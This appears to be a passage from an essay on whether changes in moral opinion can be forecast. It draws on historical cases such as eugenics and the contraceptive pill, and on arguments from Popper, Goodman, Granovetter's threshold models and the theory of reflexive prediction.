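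Someone forecasting in early 1976 from past US court decisions would have expected women to keep losing sexual harassment cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned sex discrimination at work, but between 1974 and 1976 at least four federal trial courts rejected claims by women whose supervisors had made sexual demands or advances. One judge held that a woman had lost her job because she refused an affair, not because she was a woman. Only one federal trial court had accepted such a claim by mid-1976. By 1979, appeals courts had set aside those four rejections, and in 1986 the Supreme Court unanimously accepted that sexual harassment could be illegal discrimination.

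Someone who looked beyond those cases could have made a better forecast. More women were taking paid work, the statute already existed, and feminists had started to organise. In 1976 the magazine *Redbook* reported that almost nine in ten of the 9,000 women who answered its questionnaire had experienced unwanted sexual attention at work. Women with such experiences were probably the most likely to reply, so the figure did not measure how common harassment was, but it showed that many women recognised the description. By then, however, the term "sexual harassment" already existed. A forecaster in 1950 might have predicted that women would gain more protection at work, without being able to describe this form of it.

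### Eugenics

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word *eugenics* in 1883 for the project of improving humanity by influencing who has children. In 1904 he said that eugenics had strong claims to become an orthodox religious tenet of the future, and for the next thirty years he seemed to be right.

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states had such laws by the late 1930s. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Denmark, Germany, Sweden and Norway passed sterilisation laws between 1929 and 1934. When *Fortune* magazine polled Americans in 1937, about two-thirds favoured sterilising people whom it called mental defectives. Anyone extrapolating the trend that year would have predicted more laws and wider approval, and anyone assuming no change would have predicted that the majority would last.

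Anyone who consulted educated opinion would have been more confident in both predictions. Leading biologists, university presidents and social reformers supported eugenics, and hundreds of American college courses covered it. Many supporters saw opponents, including the Catholic Church, as obstacles to science. As late as 1946, the economist John Maynard Keynes called eugenics the most important branch of sociology.

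Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under its 1933 law and later murdered many disabled people. People now commonly cite these crimes to explain the turn against eugenics, and no one could have predicted them from American laws or polls. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because geneticists had begun to criticise the science behind eugenics before the war, and sterilisations continued long after it. North Carolina carried out most of its roughly 7,600 sterilisations after 1945, and Sweden kept its sterilisation law until the 1970s.

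Moral argument theory might have predicted the change better than the trend did. Forced sterilisation restricts the liberty of the people subjected to it and harms them, so present-day Americans would probably give its opponents the argument advantage. But supporters in 1937 said that it prevented suffering and spared children from being raised by parents who could not care for them. Nobody surveyed Americans at the time about which arguments fitted which side, so the theory would again depend on scores collected with hindsight.

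The case also shows why a forecaster must specify which judgement she is predicting. Most people now condemn forced sterilisation, but many accept a couple's choice to screen embryos for a serious genetic disease, which some critics also call eugenics. A 1937 prediction that "eugenics will be rejected" would have been right about compulsion but much harder to score on screening.

### Technology and the contraceptive pill

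New technology can change moral judgements by changing what people are able to do or know. For example, Baker argues that the stethoscope and the microscope helped turn American opinion against abortion in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call this *techno-moral change*, and the contraceptive pill is one of their standard examples.

American regulators approved the pill for contraception in 1960. It made pregnancy easier to avoid, which weakened one of the main practical arguments against sex before marriage. In 1969, about two-thirds of Americans told Gallup that premarital sex was wrong, but by 1973 only about half did. To predict this change, a forecaster in 1940 who had only surveys of sexual morality would have needed to foresee both the pill and what people would do with it.

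Approval of contraception had begun to grow decades before the pill, however, so the pill was not the only cause of the change. The world's Anglican bishops condemned contraception in 1920, then accepted it in limited circumstances in 1930, by 193 votes to 67. Pope Paul VI considered the pill but still reaffirmed the Catholic ban on artificial contraception in 1968.

John Danaher, a legal scholar who studies moral revolutions, thinks people may be able to anticipate some of them. In *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020), he argues that evolution and upbringing have given people fairly regular ways of forming moral rules, and that new technologies and environments will lead people to form new rules in these ways. He cites an experiment in which people played sixty rounds of a bargaining game. In each round, one player proposed how to split $20, and neither got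 anything if the other refused. Some players received low offers first and generous ones later, and others the reverse. Players based their expectations on the offers they received, and adjusted their idea of an acceptable split accordingly.

If moral rules also adjust to what people are used to, a technology that makes a practice common may make it acceptable. A forecaster could plausibly use this to predict the direction of change, but a laboratory game about $20 is weak evidence of how far or how fast opinion on sex or death would move. Danaher describes his account as preliminary.

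Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink (2009) proposed a method for anticipating moral arguments about a particular invention. The forecaster first describes current moral views and how they came about. She then imagines the technology arriving, uses the patterns of past controversies to work out what people would argue about, and considers how those arguments might end. For a contraceptive pill in 1940, this could have produced a scenario in which unmarried women used it and churches split over it. But Swierstra and his colleagues offer such scenarios as plausible futures, without probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

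### Which cases historians remember

Abolition, footbinding and eugenics are famous because opinion or behaviour changed so much, so they cannot show how often such changes happen. Suppose people in 1780 disputed 200 practices, and moral revolutions overturned only ten of them in the next fifty years. A forecaster who predicted no change for all 200 would have been right about 95% of them, but a historian who studied only the ten overturned practices would conclude that the forecaster was always wrong.

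Most of the usual examples are also changes that people now welcome. Klenk and colleagues think selection bias is likely, and mention Baker's discussion of Nazi medical ethics as an exception. Such a selection makes it easy to believe that moral revolutions favour whoever the historian thinks was right. Eugenics helps correct this impression, because for several decades it looked like a successful cause.

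Knowing the outcome distorts judgements about how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely than those he did not tell, even when he asked them to ignore what he had told them. Readers who know that Britain abolished slavery may likewise see early signs of abolition throughout the preceding period, and treat Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who was mocked for protesting against slavery in the early eighteenth century, as a man ahead of his time. They have few similar figures to compare him with, because eccentrics whose causes failed rarely get biographies.

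Hindsight can also make a change look more mysterious than it was, if the historian stresses every accident. The best protection is to use forecasts written beforehand, such as Smith's lecture, the 1899 report on footbinding and Galton's prediction for eugenics. All three were wrong, although they came from people who knew their subject well. But these forecasts too have survived partly because they make good stories. Correct forecasts that a moral judgement would stay the same, such as the expectation in 1760 that Britons would go on condemning perjury, are rarely quoted.

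## Arguments that moral change cannot be extrapolated

A few failed forecasts, such as Adam Smith's about slavery and Francis Galton's about eugenics, do not show that nobody could have done better. Philosophers and social scientists have given more general reasons to think that forecasts of moral change will fail, however much data the forecaster has. Several of these arguments were first made about history, science or crowds.

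### Ideas nobody has had yet

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. History depends heavily on what people discover, and anyone who could work out today what people will discover next century would already have discovered it. Applied to morality, the argument is:

1. Future moral judgements will depend partly on concepts and reasons that nobody has thought of yet.
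2. Nobody can state a concept or a reason before someone has thought of it.
3. So nobody can predict the judgements that depend on those concepts and reasons.

A forecaster in 1950, for example, could not have predicted verdicts about sexual harassment under that name.

However, people can sometimes predict the direction and speed of a change without knowing what will cause it. A statistician in 1970 could reasonably have expected marathon runners to keep getting faster without foreseeing shoes with carbon plates. Changes in moral opinion are sometimes predictable in a similar way. In the global study by Strimling and colleagues, trends tended to continue whatever new arguments people heard in the meantime.

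Popper also accepted that many social predictions are possible. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him conceding that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. Much moral change seems to come from old ideas spreading, as Appiah argues of duelling and slavery. Once one person has had an idea, a forecaster can predict that it will spread, just as a doctor in 1855 who knew that dirty water carried cholera could predict that other doctors would eventually agree.

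A forecaster who projects a steady trend must assume that no new idea will reverse it. Popper criticised social scientists for confusing trends with laws, a distinction covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and one that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade.

Popper's argument succeeds against forecasts about questions nobody can yet put into words. It does not rule out forecasting how many Americans will support the death penalty in 2036, because pollsters already ask about that. New ideas could still make such a forecast wrong, so the forecaster should publish a wider range, especially for distant dates.

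### One record, many rules

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise a problem about induction. Something is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, say 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. But the rule "all emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first observed in 2051 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that people who learn by induction need some way to tell which descriptions they can project into the future.

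The same problem arises for moral forecasts:

1. Any record of past moral judgements fits more than one rule.
2. Some of those rules disagree about judgements that people have not made yet.
3. The record alone gives no reason to project one of these rules and not another.
4. So the record alone cannot support a forecast about the judgements on which the rules disagree.

Rival rules for extrapolating moral change can both be reasonable, unlike in the emerald example, where the rival rule is absurd. Over the past three centuries, many societies have extended moral and legal protection to people they used to exclude. The explanation could be that they are coming to protect every living human organism, or that they are coming to protect every being that can suffer.

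| | Every living human organism | Every being that can suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people | protected | protected |
| Women | protected | protected |
| Disabled people | protected | protected |
| Human embryos a week old | protected | not protected |
| Pigs | not protected | protected |

The two rules give the same answer for everyone in the first three rows, so the history of their inclusion cannot be evidence for one rule over the other. The rules give different answers for week-old embryos, which have no nervous system, and for pigs. Opponents of abortion and campaigners for animals both compare themselves with the abolitionists, and neither comparison gets the history wrong. A third rule, that societies protect whoever can organise and demand protection, fits much of the same history and predicts that neither embryos nor pigs will be protected.

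Goodman proposed that people should make predictions using the descriptions they have used most often in past predictions, which he called the best *entrenched*. This favors "green", which has a long history of such use, over "grue", which has none. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that this does not solve the problem. Even if it does, it would not help here, because people have made moral generalizations about both human beings and suffering for centuries, so both descriptions are well entrenched.

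A better reply is that forecasters can look at how opinion about embryos and animals has changed, as well as at which groups have gained protection. Since 1900, many countries have legalised abortion and strengthened their laws against animal cruelty, which fits the rule about suffering better than the rule about human organisms. But people also kill far more animals for food than they did in 1900, which fits neither a growing concern for every being that can suffer nor a simple story of progress. A forecaster who looks at each issue separately doesn't need to decide which rule explains them all.

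The choice between rules recurs within each issue, because the same few figures fit different curves. The footbinding forecasts, for example, differed widely depending on whether the line was straight in percentage points or in log-odds. Testing both methods on many other series would give a reason to prefer one, but it could not eliminate a rule such as "follow the log-odds line until 2030 and then reverse", which fits the data so far equally well. Still, nobody has any reason to expect a reversal in 2030, and physicists ignore equally strange rules about gravity.

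Goodman's point applies equally to predicting that the sun will rise, so it is not a reason to reject every moral forecast. It is a much more serious problem for sweeping claims, such as that the circle of moral concern always widens, because several sensible rules fit the history but differ on the cases people most want to predict.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that people often misrepresent what they think in order to fit in or stay safe, which he called *preference falsification*. A custom that most people privately dislike can therefore seem secure, then quickly lose its public support once a few people speak out. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many participants.

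The argument against forecasting is:

1. Some people voice an unpopular moral opinion only after enough others have done so.
2. How many people eventually speak depends on exactly how many others each of them is waiting for.
3. Forecasters can observe who has spoken but not what the others are waiting for.
4. So forecasters cannot tell a society on the verge of sudden change from a stable one.

The second premise comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defined a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too.

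Suppose ten villagers all privately think that a local custom is wrong, but each has a threshold for saying so, which is the number of others who must speak first. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The villager with a threshold of 0 speaks first, followed by the villager with a threshold of 1, then the villager with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have condemned the custom.

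If one threshold changes from 1 to 2, the villager with a threshold of 0 still speaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. One villager condemns the custom instead of ten, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An anonymous poll would show that everybody in both villages disapproved of it.

Granovetter describes the process with one equation:

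*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less. The process stops once *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original village, *r* goes from 0 to 10%, 20%, 30% and eventually 100%. In the altered village, *F*(10%) is 10%, so *r* stays at 10%.

Sudden jumps do not require such a neatly arranged group. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 potential rioters whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds are close together, hardly anyone riots. As they spread out, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. Someone who had watched the slow rise to six would have had no reason to expect the jump.

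Luck also affects how many people join in. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculated that about 37% of crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would contain one such person but nobody willing to be second. So at most one person would riot in just over half of crowds, while other crowds from the same city could riot in large numbers. Two towns with identical moral views could likewise differ in whether anybody challenged a custom.

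Friendships complicate matters further. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a threshold of 50%, meaning she joins once half the crowd has. If 48 out of 100 people have joined and she weights them all equally, she holds back. But if she knows 20 of them, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, she in effect sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

Anonymous surveys are an obvious way to detect hidden opinions. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the true figure became more willing to help their wives look for work. A forecaster with that survey could have known that publicly expressed attitudes might change quickly, even without knowing when.

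Knowing people's private opinions is not enough to predict a cascade, because both groups of villagers would give the same answers. Researchers could also ask people how many others would have to speak before they did, but people may not know, and being off by one about a single villager would change the prediction from ten speakers to one. The forecaster could run the model many times with slightly different thresholds. If nearly every run ended with either one speaker or ten, she should publish both outcomes with their probabilities. The average would be a bad forecast, because five or six people would hardly ever speak.

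Hidden opinion is therefore a strong reason to distrust forecasts of when people will openly challenge a practice or when a government will ban it. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of poll results, because people answer polls more or less privately. A cascade could change what they say in public without changing what they tell a pollster. But some people hide unpopular views from interviewers too, so hidden opinion can still make poll forecasts less reliable.

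### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a standard example in which an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in price. Farmers who believe the forecast plant less, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. A forecast of moral opinion could defeat itself in the same way if it alarmed the side predicted to lose into campaigning harder. It could also fulfil itself if people adopted a view because they expected it to win.

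Some economists concluded that accurate public forecasts were impossible:

1. People who hear a forecast may change their behaviour because of it.
2. If the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for this, people will react to the adjusted forecast.
3. Each further adjustment will cause a further reaction.
4. So no public forecast can be correct.

According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern took roughly this view of economic forecasts in 1928. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that the conclusion does not follow.

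Suppose 70% of people would approve of a practice in ten years if nobody published a forecast. Publishing one alarms opponents, and every two points by which it exceeds 40% cost the practice one point of support. If *P* is the forecast and *R*(*P*) is the support that results from publishing it, then:

*R*(*P*) = 70 − (*P* − 40) / 2

A forecast of 70% would reduce support to 55%. A forecast of 55% would also be wrong, because support would then be 62.5%. But a forecast of 60% would produce support of exactly 60%, so it would be correct even though it influenced opinion.

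Grunberg and Modigliani proved that if *R* is continuous and bounded, there is always a forecast for which *R*(*P*) = *P*, meaning that support equals the forecast. Support is bounded because it must lie between 0 and 100%, so it cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100%. If *R* is also continuous, so that small changes in the forecast always produce small changes in support, then support and the forecast must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100%. For several variables at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

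The theorem does not require the forecaster to find the right number by repeated correction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, criticise the philosopher Roger Buck for thinking that it does. Suppose people reacted three times as strongly, so that each point the forecast was above 60% lowered support by a point and a half, and each point below raised it by the same amount. A forecast of 60% would still be correct, but repeated correction would not reach it. A forecast of 62% would lead to support of 57%, a new forecast of 57% would lead to 64.5%, and the errors would keep growing.

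If people react abruptly, however, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if any forecast of 50% support or more frightens opponents into action and leaves support at 45%, while any lower forecast reassures them and leaves it at 55%, then every forecast is wrong. Abrupt reactions are most likely when people are waiting for one another to act, as in Granovetter's crowds. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) disputes Simon's use of the theorem altogether. One common objection is that reactions are never perfectly continuous because people come in whole numbers, but the resulting error would be tiny in a country of millions.

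The forecaster must also know how people will react to the forecast, including how much they will believe it, because the correct forecast depends on their level of belief (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). A correct forecast might therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. According to Jordan (1980, *On the predictability of economic events*), when outcomes are uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

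Perdomo proves that learning from experience can overcome some of these difficulties. A forecaster who tries many forecasts and sees what follows can learn to make forecasts that are right on average, even if people react abruptly. The method may involve choosing between forecasts at random. In the example with no correct forecast, publishing 49% half the time and 51% the other half gives an average forecast of 50% and average support of 50%, though each forecast misses by six points. The method also needs many trials, because halving the error generally takes four times as many, and someone who forecasts moral opinion twenty years ahead gets very few.

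Forecasts that are right on average can also be of little use. Perdomo shows that they can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a council's chance of passing a ban always becomes whatever a forecaster says it is. If she always says 50%, the council will pass about half of the bans and her forecasts will look perfectly calibrated, but they will predict each vote no better than a coin toss. If she had always said 100%, she would have been right every time.

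Public forecasts of moral opinion may sometimes make themselves true, because many people want to agree with those around them. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, her public forecast can come true even if she could not have predicted the outcome had she kept the forecast private. Its accuracy would then be evidence of her influence rather than her understanding.

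Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argues that philosophers were too quick to dismiss the problems raised by reflexive predictions, which influence the events they predict. This was partly because they considered only forecasts that publication makes true or false. Publication might only change an event's probability, say from 60% to 50%, which would be hard to notice in a single case. Harel suggests comparing a theory's predictions from before people believed it with those from afterwards. If only the earlier predictions were accurate, people's reaction to the theory may be the reason.

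Reflexivity, the tendency of a forecast to change what it predicts, is a small problem for most forecasts of moral opinion. Hardly anyone who answers the General Social Survey has read a forecast of its results, and a forecaster worried about influencing people can deposit a sealed forecast and open it later. Grunberg and Modigliani themselves concluded that the main difficulty in predicting society is making an accurate private forecast. Reflexivity matters more when the forecaster is a supreme court or a chatbot with millions of users.

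### Past errors and present ones

Nearly every past society accepted practices that most people now consider terrible. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, infers that ours probably does too. His conclusion is about what is in fact wrong, so using it to forecast opinion requires a further premise:

1. Most societies have been guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it.
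2. Our society is probably not an exception.
3. So our society is probably guilty of such wrongdoing without knowing it.
4. Later generations will probably recognise some of it.
5. So later generations will probably condemn some of what we now accept.

If this argument is right, at least some of today's moral judgements probably won't last. But it doesn't identify which ones, because it would apply equally to a society that kept slaves and one that burned heretics.

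Williams's second argument is that a society could be badly wrong in many different ways, so it may well be making at least one serious mistake even if each possible mistake is unlikely. If there are 20 possible mistakes, each with an independent 5% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

If each of the 20 judgements also has a 5% chance of being overturned, the best guess about each one is that it will survive. Someone who guesses this for all 20 should expect to get 19 right, but she has only a 36% chance of getting them all right. She can therefore consistently predict that at least one judgement will be overturned while predicting that each particular one will survive.

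The 64% depends on the possible mistakes being independent. Several of them might depend on the same question, such as whether animals matter as much as people. If either all 20 were real or none were, the chance of at least one would be only 5%. Other possible mistakes exclude each other, such as allowing early abortion being a grave wrong and forbidding it being one. This makes it more likely that one of the two is real than if they were independent.

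A defender of forecasting could reply that past moral mistakes followed a pattern. If most of them involved harm to people who had no say, then practices that harm prisoners or animals are more likely than others to be overturned. This would turn Williams's general warning into a useful forecast, but only if practices that harm those without a say are abandoned more often than other practices. Appiah's three signs depend on the same kind of untested claim.

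The fourth premise is also open to doubt. A society can stay wrong, or replace one mistake with another, so the number of mistakes it is making does not determine how many its descendants will notice. A forecaster could avoid this issue by leaving out moral truth and arguing only that each generation has condemned something its grandparents accepted, so the next one will too. That prediction is reasonable, but it extrapolates from the past, so anyone who thinks moral change cannot be extrapolated has to reject it as well.

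Williams's argument is therefore a good reason not to be certain that present judgements will last, but it does not show that any particular one is likely to change. It may still be useful to someone who does not need to know which judgement will change, such as a drafter deciding how hard a constitution should be to amend.

### Whether moral opinion will converge

Moral realists think that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone believes about them. One needs further assumptions to infer from this that people will agree more and more as they discover the truth, as chemists came to agree about the elements, or to infer from the absence of such truth that people will always disagree.

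Whether people's beliefs converge depends on what influences those beliefs, and the existence of a fact matters only if it is one of the influences. The number of stars in our galaxy is either odd or even, whatever anyone thinks, but people's guesses will not converge because nobody has a way to find out. Almost everyone in Britain agrees about which side of the road to drive on, even though driving on the left is correct only by custom.

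Some realists think moral facts influence people's beliefs. Michael Huemer argued in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that many societies have moved towards liberal values over the centuries, and that the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths. But moral argument theory predicts a similar movement without assuming any moral truths, only that most people find certain arguments persuasive. Rising wealth could also have moved many countries in the same direction. The shared trend is therefore weak evidence for realism, and to predict whether it will continue, a forecaster has to find out which of these is causing it.

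Realism is also compatible with lasting error. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argued that natural selection shaped people's basic values by favouring those that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If moral truths are independent of this process, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those values to match them. Street takes this as a reason to reject realism, but a realist who accepted her account of where values come from could expect people all over the world to agree and be wrong.

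Opponents of moral realism can also expect agreement. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that there were no objective moral values, suggested in *Ethics* (1977) that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. If he was right, moral opinions should converge or diverge as ways of life do. If moral truth instead depends on each person's deepest values, careful reflection will lead people to agree only if those values are similar to begin with.

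Moral realists who are confident that moral views will converge on the truth can still disagree about what that truth is. If one thinks abortion is permissible and another thinks it is seriously wrong, each will predict that everyone will eventually agree with them. Their forecasts depend on their own moral views, and people tend to overestimate how far others will come to share their views. Realism also gives no timescale for convergence. If the truth about abortion became widely accepted only in the year 3000, realism could be correct and still not help predict any poll this century.

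Moral realists and anti-realists both need a theory of how people come to hold moral beliefs before they can make a forecast. A realist might say that education helps people to see moral truths, while an anti-realist might say that it merely changes which arguments people find convincing. Both could predict that graduates' opinions will spread as more people go to university. The next survey could test that prediction, but its results would not show which of them is right about moral truth.
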